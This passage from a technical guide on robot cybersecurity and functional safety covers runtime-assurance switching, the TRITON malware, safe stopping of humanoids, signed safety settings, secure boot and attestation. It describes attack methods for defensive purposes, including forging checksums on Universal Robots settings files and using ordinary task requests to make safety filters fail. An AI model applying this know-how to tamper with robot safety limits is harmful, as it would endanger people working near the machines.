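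The simple controller can be just a fixed manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one that automatically rolls a fighter aircraft and pulls up to keep it from hitting the ground.

The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety constraint, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the robot within the constraints from then on. A robot moving fast towards a wall is in an admissible state until it hits, but its state stops being recoverable well before that. Because the decision module checks only at intervals, designers shrink the recoverable region by the most that the state can change between two checks.

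Suppose a wheeled robot approaches a wall at 1.2 metres per second, and its simple controller can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking rate, which gives 0.72 metres. The decision module checks every tenth of a second, and in that time the complex controller could speed the robot up to 1.3 metres per second and move it 0.125 metres closer. The robot would then need 0.845 metres to stop, so the module should switch to the simple controller when the wall is 0.97 metres away.

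If a wet floor halves the braking, the right distance becomes about 1.8 metres, and a module still set to 0.97 metres switches far too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as the general constraint on the method, since the switching can be only as good as the designers' knowledge of the recoverable region.

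Jäger and colleagues applied the architecture to a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its path on a pavement 2 metres wide. A controller trained by trial and error drove the robot, and an established geometric path-follower was the backup. In simulations, with some support from early field tests, the combination kept the robot safe and performed about as well as existing controllers. The system returned control to the trained controller only after a minimum time, because rapid switching can make a robot unstable even when each controller is stable alone.

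Returning to operation automatically after a stop is a poor idea if an intruder has compromised the robot, because it gives control back to the software that caused the problem. Ding and colleagues handled this better in the Siemens cell for the Unitree G1 by making every stop last until an operator had cleared the cause and acknowledged it by hand.

Where the architecture's parts run determines whether it can withstand an intruder. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original version protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all the parts share an operating system, a crash of that system also stops the simple controller. *S3A* (2012) uses a version that puts the simple controller and the decision module on a separate programmable chip, where they can keep working after malware has infected the main processor. The design assumes that trusted engineers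 update the system only in person.

The trusted parts also need their own sensors. If the decision module gets the distance to the wall from the application computer, an intruder on that computer can keep reporting 5 metres until the robot hits the wall.

### TRITON and the programming switch

In 2017 intruders placed malware, now known as TRITON, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers shut the plant down in an emergency, much as a robot's safety controller stops the robot. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The intruders moved from the office network through the plant's control network to the safety system, and the malware gave them complete remote control of it. Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly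 that several controllers detected, and the plant went into its safe state. Investigators discovered the attack while looking into that shutdown.

The controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line, had a physical key switch that was supposed to prevent this. *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems, states that the malware could be installed only with the switch in its programming position. People had evidently left it there. According to Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, few operational staff outside maintenance and support thought much about the position of such switches before 2017.

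ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), which uses another name for the malware, explains that once installed, it responded to the intruders whatever the position of the key, so turning the key back afterwards would not have been enough to stop them. The controller's firmware was stored in read-only memory, but the malware changed the copy that was running. Read-only memory therefore protects the firmware a controller starts with, but the running copy needs separate protection.

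ICS-CERT recommends locked cabinets, an isolated network and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key is in the programming position. It acknowledges that many plants reprogram their safety systems often, so the key can't always stay in the running position. Most robots, however, can stop for a program change. A designer can therefore add a second contact to the programming switch that keeps the safe torque off function active. The robot then cannot move while its safety controller accepts changes, and anyone who forgets to turn the key back will notice when they try to start work.

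The switch also has to block every route into the controller. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* (2020) describes flaws in the module that connects Triconex controllers to a network. An intruder could exploit them while the key is in the running position, hide malware in the module and wait for somebody to turn the key. Dragos expects similar weaknesses in other makers' controllers with add-on network modules. A switch that physically disconnects the signal that allows writing to memory is safer than one that software reads before deciding whether to allow writing. The design is safer still if the networked part cannot load programs.

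ICS-CERT notes that a corrupted safety controller causes damage only if the process it guards also goes wrong. At a plant, an intruder may need a second attack to make that happen, but an intruder on a robot may well have come through the application computer and already control the motion.

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

A humanoid that loses torque in mid-stride can fall on someone, whereas everything so far assumes that a robot without torque is fairly harmless. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because the usual safety standards also assume that cutting the power is safe. If the centre of mass of a 41-kilogram G1 drops by 0.6 metres, the fall releases about 240 joules, twelve times the energy of the uncapped arm, though only part of it would reach a person underneath. An intruder could make the robot fall by triggering a hardwired stop in mid-stride.

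This objection is right for routine stops but weaker when an attacker controls the robot's software. A falling robot reaches roughly its own height, plus the distance its momentum carries it, and then stays down. A robot that still has power and is under an attacker's control can follow people, get up and strike again. An independent power cut is worth having for such attacks, provided that the button is out of the robot's reach and people know to stand clear before they press it.

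For routine stops, the robot needs a small protected controller that performs a single manoeuvre, such as sitting down or kneeling, before the power goes off. This is another use of the simplex architecture. When the robot is kneeling, its centre of mass might have only 0.25 metres left to fall, which would release about 100 joules, and a fall from sitting would release even less. A hardware timer can then cut the power whether or not the manoeuvre worked. If the timer allows 3 seconds and an intruder has also compromised the protected controller, a robot walking at 1 metre per second covers 3 metres before it loses power, so people should keep at least that much extra distance.

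Manufacturers have started to build parts of this. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit, a humanoid for warehouses and factories, has a Category 1 stop, an emergency stop button and a safety controller whose functions meet performance level d. A rating for the controller that triggers a stop doesn't automatically cover the software that keeps the robot upright during the stop. ISO's standard for self-balancing industrial robots is still a committee draft.

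Even a protected controller can't stop a robot safely from every posture. A robot caught on one foot, leaning forward with a box, may fall whatever the controller does. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the stoppability of a state as the probability that a fixed fallback controller, starting from that state, brings the robot to a stable stand within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint. A state counts as stoppable if this probability is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses.

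A neural network estimates how likely the fallback is to succeed. It was trained on the results of running the fallback from a large number of simulated states, with extra samples near the boundary between success and failure. The network was then used on a real G1, where it can trigger a stop before the robot enters a posture from which stopping would fail.

With α at 0.99, a robot that makes two emergency stops on each of 250 working days could fall up to five times a year if every stop began at the threshold. Most stops would begin from easier postures, but a 1 per cent failure rate is still far higher than a rated safety function allows. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, describe its output as probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee.

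An intruder could also put the robot in postures the network was not trained on, because Sun and colleagues deliberately limited the training to postures that arise in normal work on a known task. Little evidence supports the network's predictions for other postures. Checking the fallback as the robot moves could address this. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks at run time can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe, and demonstrated this on groups of F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks. Walking robots would need a reliable prediction of how their feet will meet the floor, which is harder to get than a prediction of an aircraft's flight path.

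The protected controller also depends on every joint sensor and motor drive in the legs. If the application computer can replace the drives' firmware, the controller may send correct commands that the drives don't carry out. Even a minimal trusted part of a humanoid is therefore much bigger than a relay, and all of it needs protection from remote changes.

The design of a robot's body can remove some of the danger of losing power. A drive can short-circuit a motor's windings when the power goes off, which makes the joint resist movement and slows the collapse, although a biped on one foot will still tip over. A robot with four legs or a low, wheeled base is much less dangerous without power. An owner who wants a stop that no software can defeat should choose a wheeled robot for work next to people on a flat floor.

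### Limits that nobody can correct

If an intruder can't change a limit remotely, the manufacturer can't repair it remotely either. On 10 February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration told AECL that the Therac-25 needed a hardware interlock and asked it to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment. Canada's regulator did the same, and Leveson and Turner report that its recommendation was to last until August. If a technician needs 3 hours to fit a new gearbox, refitting a fleet of 1,000 robots would take 3,000 hours, not counting travel, while a new software limit could reach the whole fleet overnight.

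Owners may be slow to install a fix on equipment that is awkward to update. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the Triconex controller's software in June 2018, but nearly four years later the FBI warned that vulnerable versions were still in use.

A speed cap that is too strict can give a robot's owner a strong reason to look for a way around it. Ignoring acceleration, moving a part 1 metre takes 2 seconds at 0.5 metres per second and half a second at 2 metres per second. At 5,000 moves a day, the slower arm loses about two hours. Many of the robot users whom Quarta and colleagues surveyed had already customised their safety measures.

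It makes sense to fix in hardware only the ceiling that no intended job should exceed, and to keep the lower limits that vary by task in protected settings. The gap between the ceiling and a task's limit determines how much an intruder can gain. A ceiling at twice the working speed allows four times the kinetic energy, and one at eight times the working speed allows 64 times.

The cap should be based on what people can tolerate, with some margin for later changes to the robot. For the 10-kilogram arm, the chest limit of 1.6 joules corresponds to about 0.56 metres per second, so a cap of 0.5 is acceptable but 0.6 is too high. If the owner later fits a heavier gripper that raises the effective mass to 14 kilograms, the arm reaches 1.75 joules at 0.5 metres per second, so the same cap is now too high. The only remedies are then a lighter gripper, a lower software limit or a new gearbox.

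## Protecting safety settings

Someone can make a robot dangerous by changing the stored limits that its code enforces, without altering the code itself. Suppose a virtual wall keeps an arm 40 centimetres away from a bench where a person works. The code compares the arm's position with the stored position of the wall and stops the arm there. If an intruder moves the stored wall 60 centimetres towards the bench, the code will stop the arm 20 centimetres past the bench's edge, and a check of the code would find nothing wrong.

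### Why the limits cannot be frozen

A manufacturer can't fix these limits at the factory, because it doesn't know which tool the arm will hold or where people will stand. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of cobots, has the integrator set them. The integrator is the company that installs the arm for a particular use. As IOActive explains, only the installed robot counts as a complete machine. The integrator assesses its risks and then limits its force, momentum, speed and workspace. The integrator can also limit the direction of the tool, for example to keep a sharp edge from pointing at the operator. Universal Robots lists unauthorised changes to the safety settings among the hazards the integrator must consider.

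The 2017 survey by Quarta and colleagues drew 20 answers from 50 experts. Of the 18 who said whether they had customised their safety measures, 11 (about 60 per cent) had. Even if these 18 had been a random sample of robot users, the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent, and most respondents were academics. Some of the customisations, such as extra sensors that track people, also don't loosen the safety measures.

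Five of 18 respondents had no access control on their robots, and nine said employees were not accountable for changes to the robot's program. If a workplace doesn't record who makes program changes, it may not record who changes speed limits either.

### The Universal Robots case

In 2017 IOActive showed how an intruder on the network could replace the safety settings of three Universal Robots arms, the UR3, UR5 and UR10. The attack combined six flaws. Several network services on the controller did not check who was sending them commands. One of these services rejected direct requests to change safety settings, but it had a memory error through which an intruder could take over the controller's operating system. The intruder could then replace the file containing the safety settings to change the speed limits, remove the virtual walls and disable emergency buttons and sensors.

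Integrators commonly wrote the checksum of the approved settings on a note attached to the robot, so that anyone could compare it with the current value. IOActive made an altered file with the same checksum, so this comparison would not reveal the change. Such tampering could have severe consequences, because even a slow-moving UR5 has more than enough force to fracture a skull, according to work by a robotics laboratory in Montreal that IOActive cites.

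For the demonstration, IOActive ran the robot's real control program in the manufacturer's simulator. The result is good evidence that the program accepted forged settings, but weaker evidence about a physical arm, which also has two safety processors with their own firmware.

*Security Analysis of Software Updates for Industrial Robots* (Chan, Chow and Tang, 2022) later reported a related weakness in a physical robot, a UR3, on which a password protects the safety settings. The robot stored the password in an unprotected file. Anyone who could write to that file could replace the password or turn off the password requirement, and then change every limit through the normal screens.

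### What the manufacturer has changed since

IOActive reported the flaws to manufacturers in January 2017. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*, Rethink Robotics fixed the flaws in its cobots in February, but Universal Robots had not fixed those in its own when IOActive published the details.

It is hard to tell when Universal Robots fixed each flaw. IOActive attacked version 3.3.4 of the software. Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 3.4.x.x* has an entry under version 3.4.4 that reads only "Security fixes". In the forum thread *Security Fixes in Controller Version 3.4.4*, a customer asked what the fixes affected and was told only that they would not change how he should use the robot. At least one flaw remained in version 3.4.5, which still ran programs from the network without checking who had sent them, according to CISA's 2018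 advisory *Universal Robots Robot Controllers*. The advisory credits IOActive's researchers with disclosing this flaw first. It lists restrictions on access to the robot and its network as remedies, but no corrected version.

Later releases of PolyScope, the software behind the robot's control panel, gave owners more control over access to the robot. Version 5.10 added switches for turning off network services and a way to restrict incoming connections, according to Universal Robots' *Release of URCap SDK 1.12.0, Polyscope 5.10 and 3.15*. Owners still had to use these controls themselves, and Universal Robots' *Secure setup of UR cobots* tells them to disable the services they don't need and replace the default administrator password. Version 5.17 put all the system settings behind that password, according to Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 5.17.x.x*.

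On the newer PolyScope X, network services are off at delivery. Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment* describes a separate password for the safety settings and a log of security-relevant changes. It also lists some interfaces that cannot authenticate whoever connects to them. Universal Robots' *Safety Configuration* prints the default safety password, so integrators need to change it.

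Madsen announced in *Release of PolyScope 5.12 with PROFIsafe* that the checksum would also change, from four characters to eight, to support PROFIsafe, a protocol for exchanging safety signals with other factory equipment. Existing installations keep the short checksum until someone changes their safety settings. Madsen still calls the value a CRC, a type of checksum, and mentions no key or signature.

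Two problems from 2026 show that network access remains a weak point. In March, Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026) warned that in versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, some network services kept running when the screen showed them as disabled. Some also accepted remote commands while a person, possibly within the arm's reach, was controlling it from the pendant. An outsider could exploit this only if the user had opened network ports that are closed by default. The company knew of no incidents.

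In May, Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed that an intruder could run commands on the controller's operating system without logging in if a particular service was enabled and reachable. IOActive had used this kind of access to replace the safety settings nine years earlier. Version 5.25.1 fixes both problems, so owners of PolyScope 5 robots should install it or a later version.

### Checksums, keyed codes and signatures

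A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so if a failing memory chip scrambles a settings file at random, the file will still match its checksum about once in 65,536 times. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, each with one such fault a year, a damaged file would pass the check about once every 65 years.

A forger can make an altered file pass the check because the checksum calculation is public and uses no secret. If the robot compares the file with a checksum stored beside it, the forger can replace that checksum with one computed from the altered file. If the checksum is written on a note instead, the forger must make the altered file produce the same value, and can do so by changing parts of the file that don't affect the robot. Random changes would succeed after about 65,536 attempts on average, which takes less than a tenth of a second at a million attempts a second. For a CRC, the forger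 can calculate the right changes directly.

Longer checksums are better at catching accidental damage. Universal Robots gives the factory default of the new format as CCCC CCCC, which suggests that the characters are hexadecimal digits. Eight of them make 32 bits, so random damage would go undetected about once in 4.3 billion times. But a forger can calculate a matching 32-bit CRC almost as easily as a 16-bit one.

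A cryptographic hash would make the note much more useful. Anyone can also compute it without a key, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same value. With a 256-bit hash, the forger could not make an altered file match the note. The forger could still replace a hash stored beside the file, so the approved value has to be stored somewhere the forger can't change it.

A keyed code, also called a message authentication code, includes a secret key in the calculation. A 128-bit code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. But the robot needs the same key to check the code, so anyone who extracts the key from one robot can approve settings for every robot that shares it. Chan and colleagues found a shared key protecting updates in the Universal Robots software. It was the same in every version they examined,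 from 3.5.4 to 3.14.3.

A digital signature avoids this weakness, because the robot checks it with a public key that cannot produce signatures. An intruder who copies everything in the robot's memory still cannot sign new limits.

| | Checksum | Keyed code | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needed to create it** | Nothing secret | A secret key | A private key |
| **Needed to check it** | Nothing secret | The same secret key | A public key |
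| **What someone who copies one robot's memory can do** | Forge settings for any robot | Forge settings for every robot with that key | Read the settings, but not forge them |
| **Best use** | Finding accidental damage | Protecting settings stored within one robot | Sending approved settings to robots |

A robot can use signatures, keyed codes and checksums together. The integrator signs the settings on a separate device, and the safety controller verifies the signature when it receives them. If the application computer has to store the settings, the safety controller can add a keyed code, using a key that never leaves the controller's hardware, and check that code at every start. A checksum can catch transmission errors with little computation.

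Signatures also require someone to issue the keys, guard them and replace them when a technician leaves. Quarta and colleagues propose that the manufacturer issue a certificate to each customer, which could then sign settings only for its own robots. The technician's private key could be stored on a smart card that plugs into the pendant. If the card is lost, the robot may be unable to accept new settings until someone replaces it, so the owner needs a spare card in a safe.

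A settings file can have a valid signature and still be wrong for the robot. For example, an old file approved for a lighter gripper still has a valid signature, and so does a file made for another robot. The signed data should therefore include the robot's serial number and a version number that only increases. The safety controller has to store the highest version number it has accepted, using memory that the application computer cannot reset.

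### Correct settings in the wrong place

Settings may be unsafe for the robot's surroundings even if nobody has altered them. This can happen with an optimisation-based safety filter, a program that sits between the motion planner and the motors and changes a requested motion as little as possible while trying to prevent a collision.

The filter uses a safety index φ, which is zero or negative when the robot is safe and positive when it is too close to something. In the simplest case, φ = d_min − d, where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. If the robot's state is x and the planner requests the command u_ref, the filter solves

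minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to φ̇(x, u) ≤ ρ(φ(x)) and u ∈ U

Here U is the set of commands that the motors can carry out, and φ̇ is the rate at which the safety index would change. The filter picks the command closest to the requested one from those in U that keep the safety index from rising faster than the rule ρ permits. When the robot is already too close, the rule requires the index to fall. One common type, the control barrier function, uses ρ(φ) = −λφ, where λ is a stored setting.

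Suppose d_min is 10 centimetres and λ is 2 per second. A hand 30 centimetres from an obstacle has φ = −0.2 metres, so it may approach at no more than 0.4 metres per second. If the planner commands 1 metre per second, the filter cuts the speed to 0.4. At 15 centimetres the limit is 0.1 metres per second, and inside 10 centimetres the hand has to back away.

Suppose the arm can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. With λ at 2, the filter begins to slow an arm moving at 1 metre per second when it is 60 centimetres from the obstacle, and the arm can brake as hard as the filter requires. With λ at 20, the same formula and code begin to slow the arm only when it is 15 centimetres away. The arm needs 20 centimetres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 0.5 metres per second.

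Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, tested seven filters: the control barrier function, two types that intervene only at the boundary of the safe region, and four variants that relax the rule when no command can satisfy it. They identify two ways a filter's settings can be wrong. If the filter requires too slow an escape, an arm with momentum can reach the obstacle before turning around. If it requires too fast an escape, the motors can't deliver it and the calculation has no solution. The filters also plan only the next step, so they may steer the robot out of one difficulty and into a position it can't recover from.

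The researchers exploited these weaknesses with ordinary task requests. In their example, a hospital robot is delivering medicine when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water. The robot can do either job safely from where it starts. But after the errand, it resumes the delivery from a different posture, and the filter may fail during the delivery. The attacker uses only the interface available to every visitor and changes no code, settings or sensor readings.

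In simulated scenes with a single obstacle, the researchers found a harmful extra stop for each of the seven filters, although they also chose where to put the obstacle. They then repeated one randomly selected case per filter on a real Unitree G1, moving only its upper body near a stationary obstacle, and the failures recurred. In the case they describe most fully, the arm completed its original movement without touching anything but struck the obstacle when it made an extra stop.

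They also tried to repair one simulated case by raising the escape rate the filter required. This prevented the collision at first, but the failure returned when they raised the rate further. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle changed during the movement, for instance from the wrist to the elbow, and the motors could not move every part away fast enough. Only a narrow range of rates worked, and that range differs between tasks and obstacles.

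The researchers' search program found 3,277 harmful errands, 1.86 times the 1,760 that random search found in the same number of trials. The 1.86 figure also appears in the paper's introduction, but the figure in its abstract is three times. The number of scenarios is 35 in the text but 40 in the results table, and the table's percentages fit 40.

The result for random search matters more to an owner, because it shows that a visitor with no bad intentions could cause a failure. About 35 per cent of randomly chosen errands did so. However, the researchers chose scenarios they already knew to be vulnerable, and they could not estimate how common these are. They also assumed that the attacker knows the filter, its settings, the obstacles' positions and the robot's planned task. Someone without that knowledge would find it harder to cause a collision on purpose.

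Bao and colleagues suggest that robots should not accept new errands in the middle of tasks they have already scheduled. This makes a robot less useful in a hospital or restaurant, where interruptions are common. If an owner needs the robot to accept errands mid-task, the approval of the settings should name the room and the kinds of tasks it covers, and the tests should include interrupted tasks. A filter also shouldn't be the only protection. If a separate speed cap limits the arm in the worked example to 0.5 metres per second, the arm can stop in 5 centimetres and doesn't reach the obstacle even with λ at 20.

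### Bounds in the safety controller

The safety controller should store a permitted range for each setting and refuse values outside it, whoever sends them. If a robot arm's jobs need speeds between 0.1 and 0.4 metres per second, the controller can reject any setting above 0.4. An intruder who steals a technician's password then gains little, because the designers have already considered the worst setting the controller will accept.

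Checking each setting against its own range doesn't catch every dangerous combination. An arm may be harmless when it moves a heavy tool slowly or a light tool fast, but dangerous when it moves a heavy tool fast. The controller can calculate the kinetic energy and reject settings that exceed an energy limit. This works only if the stored tool mass is correct, so whoever changes the tool should weigh the new one.

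The designer has to decide for each setting whether changing it in one direction is always safer, and require approval for changes in both directions if neither is. For a maximum speed, it is usually reasonable to let anyone lower the limit and require approval only for raising it. A filter's escape rate needs approval in both directions, because Bao and colleagues found failures at both ends of the range. So does a limit on grip force, because lowering it could make the robot drop its load.

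The controller also needs a rule for what to do when it finds no valid settings, for instance after a memory fault. If it loaded wide default limits, an intruder could loosen the limits by damaging the settings file. A better rule is to refuse to move, or to allow only slow movement under built-in limits.

### Approval by someone at the robot

A valid signature shows that someone's private key was used to sign the settings, but an intruder may have used it without the owner's knowledge. The robot can therefore also require someone to turn a key switch or press a button on the machine itself. The switch should be wired to the safety controller, which accepts one change and then blocks others until the switch is used again. Quarta and colleagues recommend a hardwired switch for critical changes because a compromised pendant could falsely report that the operator had agreed.

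A switch that protects safety settings should physically disconnect the signal that permits writing, as a safety controller's programming switch does. The Universal Robots arms in the March 2026 notice relied on software to reject remote commands, and some services accepted them anyway.

This requirement slows down an attack on a whole fleet, because an intruder who wants to change the limits on 1,000 robots needs someone to approve the change at each one. It also slows down the owner, who needs about 83 hours of work to make a legitimate change to the fleet at 5 minutes a robot. For limits that change several times a day, the integrator can approve a few sets of limits in advance, one for each job, and let the application computer choose among them. An intruder can then select the wrong set but can't create a new one, so every set should be tolerable even if the robot uses it at the wrong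 time.

Manuals often reserve this work for particular people. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*, for instance, allows only qualified and authorised staff to commission its safety controllers. Anyone with the switch's key can turn it, so the owner still has to control who has that key. The signature records whose private key was used to approve the limits, and a log can record when somebody turned the switch. Requiring both the signature and the switch makes sense, with different people signing the limits and turning the switch where there are enough staff.

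### A display that the application computer cannot alter

The person at the robot needs to see what they are approving. On PolyScope X, the safety checksum appears in a sidebar of the main screen, according to Universal Robots' *Software Handbook PolyScope X* (2026). On any robot, an intruder who controls the computer that draws the screen can display the old limits and checksum while the safety controller uses new ones. A stronger checksum doesn't prevent this. The March notice describes a similar mismatch without an intruder, in which the screen showed services as disabled while they were running.

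A small display connected directly to the safety controller avoids this problem. It can have just two lines of text, with a button to step through the limits and the date of the last change. The application computer should not be able to write to it. During a change, the display should show the old and new values side by side before the person turns the key.

The display should show limits in ordinary units. A 256-bit hash in hexadecimal has 64 characters, and few people will check them all against a written copy at the start of every shift. "Maximum speed 0.25 m/s" is easier to check, and an operator may notice that it is wrong for the job even if the signature is valid. With that limit, the tool should take at least 4 seconds to travel 1 metre, so operators can also test the display by timing the robot.

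## Starting only trusted code and detecting changes

A safety controller can be relied on to check the signature on its settings only if its own code is genuine, because an intruder who replaces the code can remove the check. Secure boot addresses this with a start-up sequence in which each stage verifies the signature of the next before running it. The sequence begins with the root of trust, the hardware and first code that the device relies on without checking.

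*SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) catalogues 39 attacks on humanoids and 35 defences, based on 89 studies. The threats it discusses include firmware tampering, and the countermeasures include secure boot. It also scores the overall security of three robots, Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, at between 39.9 and 79.5 per cent, but an overall score can hide a missing check in a single motor drive. The survey also found that hardware researchers mostly study individual devices and seldom examine how one compromised part helps an intruder reach the rest.

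### From the key in hardware to the application

Before a robot leaves the factory, the manufacturer burns a 256-bit hash of its public key into the application computer's processor. It uses fuses, tiny links that can change once and never change back. The first code sits in read-only memory on the same chip. When the power comes on, the computer goes through four stages:

1. The read-only code loads the boot loader and the manufacturer's public key from storage. It hashes the key, compares the result with the fuses, and then uses the key to check the boot loader's signature.
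2. The boot loader checks the signature on the kernel, the part of the operating system that has full control of the hardware.
3. The kernel checks the drivers, libraries and system files.
4. The operating system checks the robot's own programs, such as the planner or the walking software, and starts them.

An intruder can put a different public key in storage, but its hash won't match the fuses.

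Stage 3 can be slow, because reading 8 gigabytes of software at 500 megabytes per second takes 16 seconds. Many systems therefore use a hash tree. They divide the storage into blocks of 4 kilobytes, hash each block, hash the hashes in groups of 128, and continue until a single hash remains, which the manufacturer signs. Eight gigabytes make about 2 million blocks, so the tree has three levels above them. Checking one block takes four hashes, so the computer can do it whenever it reads the block. This also catches changes to the storage after start-up.

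The chain protects only the files it covers. If the last verified program runs a script from a folder that anyone can write to, an intruder can put code there that will run at every start. Makris warned of hidden software in the start-up routine of Unitree robots, and a chain that covered every start-up script would keep such software from running after a restart.

Encrypted firmware still needs a signature, because encryption hides the code but doesn't prove who made it. Quarta and colleagues found that ABB's controller encrypted some safety-critical files with keys that anyone with the firmware could work out.

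### Motor drives, safety controller and handheld panel

A robot with secure boot on its application computer may still accept any firmware in its other parts, so each of those parts needs its own check.

| Part | What altered firmware could do | What should verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Motor drive** | Ignore a speed or current limit, or report false joint positions | A small boot loader in the drive's locked memory |
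| **Safety controller** | Ignore a stop button or a limit | A root of trust separate from the application computer's |
| **Handheld panel** | Show a false state, or send commands that the operator never gave | The panel's own root of trust |
| **Safety sensor** | Report an empty room | A boot loader in the sensor's locked memory |

Each part has to verify its own code. If the application computer verifies the drives' firmware instead, an intruder on that computer can skip the check. The safety controller should start first and keep safe torque off active until every other part that can affect motion has passed its check.

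The handheld panel in the ABB case had no such check, so Quarta and colleagues could make it report that the motors were off when they were on. They used a real IRB140, an arm that can carry 6 kilograms, running version 5.13 of ABB's RobotWare software. They changed the text in the panel's boot image, and the panel loaded the altered image at the next restart. The experiment showed that the panel would run an image from anyone, but it did not measure how operators would react to the false display. The researchers also confirmed with ABB that their findings applied to the latest version of RobotWare 6 at the time.

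The panel fetched its image from the main computer, and ABB later closed several routes into that computer. Versions 5.15.13, 5.61.07 and 6.04 contain the last of the fixes that Quarta and colleagues list. They list no version that corrects the missing signature, so an intruder who finds another way into the main computer may still be able to alter the panel. Owners should ask ABB in writing whether their panels now verify a signature.

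Customers also write their own robot programs, which the manufacturer can't sign in advance. Quarta and colleagues suggest checking signatures on these programs only in automatic mode, so that programmers can try out changes on the panel before signing them. But people stand closest to the arm in manual mode, so skipping the check there is reasonable only if hardware enforces the reduced speed and stops the arm when the operator releases the enabling switch. Skipping it would be risky on a robot like YuMi, where software selected the mode.

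### An intruder in a running robot

Secure boot checks code when it starts, so it doesn't stop an attacker who takes over a system that is already running. The TRITON malware changed the running copy of the firmware but not the read-only original. The flaws in Unitree's robots were in the manufacturer's own firmware, which would have passed any signature check.

Restarting helps a little. If a robot restarts every 30 days, an intruder who arrives at a random moment and stays only in working memory remains for 15 days on average. Restarting every night reduces this to 12 hours, but the intruder can then get back in through the same flaw.

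Memory protection makes it harder for an attacker to use a software bug to take control of the robot, though it doesn't remove the bug. A processor with a memory management unit can give each program its own area of memory and stop it from accessing other programs' memory. The operating system can also prevent data from running as code, place programs at unpredictable addresses, and put a marker value in memory that reveals an overflow.

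The main computer in the ABB controller had none of them. All its code ran with full privileges, so an attacker could take over the machine through a memory error in one network service. Its operating system, VxWorks, had offered separation between programs on suitable processors since 2004, but Quarta and colleagues found that newer versions of RobotWare still didn't use it more than 12 years later.

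Manufacturers have a reason to hesitate because switching between protected areas takes time. A control loop that runs 1,000 times a second has 1 millisecond per cycle, so ten switches of 5 microseconds each would use 5 per cent of it. Most robots can tolerate this, but the designer has to measure the worst case because a late motor command can also be dangerous.

Safety code is best kept on its own processor with its own memory. The link to the application computer then becomes the route for an attack, so its messages should be short and have a fixed format. If a message can hold only a stop request and a speed between 0 and 1.2 metres per second, an intruder can do very little with it. The safety controller should still check every value as untrusted input.

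Debug ports can bypass all of this. Engineers use them to read and change a processor's memory during development, and if a port is left open, anyone who connects a cable can do the same. Even a port that only sends information can help an attacker. The ABB controller sent detailed debugging messages through a serial port, which made its software easier for the researchers to study. The cabinet lock was meant to prevent electric shocks, and someone could get past it with a screwdriver.

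A manufacturer can permanently close a robot's debug port by blowing a fuse, but its engineers then lose a way to investigate the robot if it fails. Alternatively, the port can open only for a signed request that names that robot's serial number. Opening it should erase the robot's secret keys and keep the motors off until a technician sets the robot up again.

### Attestation

The safety controller can't directly detect which code another part of the robot has started, so it needs attestation, a signed report from that part's protected hardware stating which software the part has started.

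The hardware keeps a register R that starts at zero. Before each stage runs, the previous stage computes its hash m and the hardware updates the register:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can add to the register in this way but can't set it to a chosen value, and only a restart returns it to zero. If an intruder changes any stage or the order of the stages, the final value is different.

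To request a report, the safety controller sends the device a random number. The device signs this number together with R, using a private key that never leaves its hardware. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old report. The safety controller then compares R with a list of approved values. If five components each have three approved versions, R can take 3⁵ = 243 values, so devices usually send the separate hashes as well. The safety controller can check each hash against a short list and recompute R from the hashes.

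An owner's server can request the same reports to find robots with unexpected software. But the report describes only what the device started, so a robot that an intruder takes over an hour after startup still produces a clean one. A safety controller can detect some of these later changes by hashing its own code again while it runs. Hashing 1 megabyte of code at 10 megabytes per second takes a tenth of a second, which the controller can spread over a minute. This detects altered code but not altered data, because data changes all the time in normal operation.

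### Logs that show tampering

An intruder who changes a speed limit may also want to delete the record of the change. A tamper-evident log makes such deletions visible by linking each entry to the one before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i)

If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An intruder with full control of the robot could recompute them all, so the robot has to send the latest hash somewhere else at regular intervals. If the interval is 10 minutes, the intruder can rewrite at most the last 10 minutes of the log without contradicting a hash the owner already has. The robot should send the hash even when nothing has happened, so that a missing message warns the owner that someone may have cut the log short.

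The log should record every start, failed check, settings change, mode change and trip of a hardwired limit. A thousand entries a day at 200 bytes each add up to 73 megabytes a year, so a robot can store 20 years of them on a cheap memory card. The law may require some of these records.

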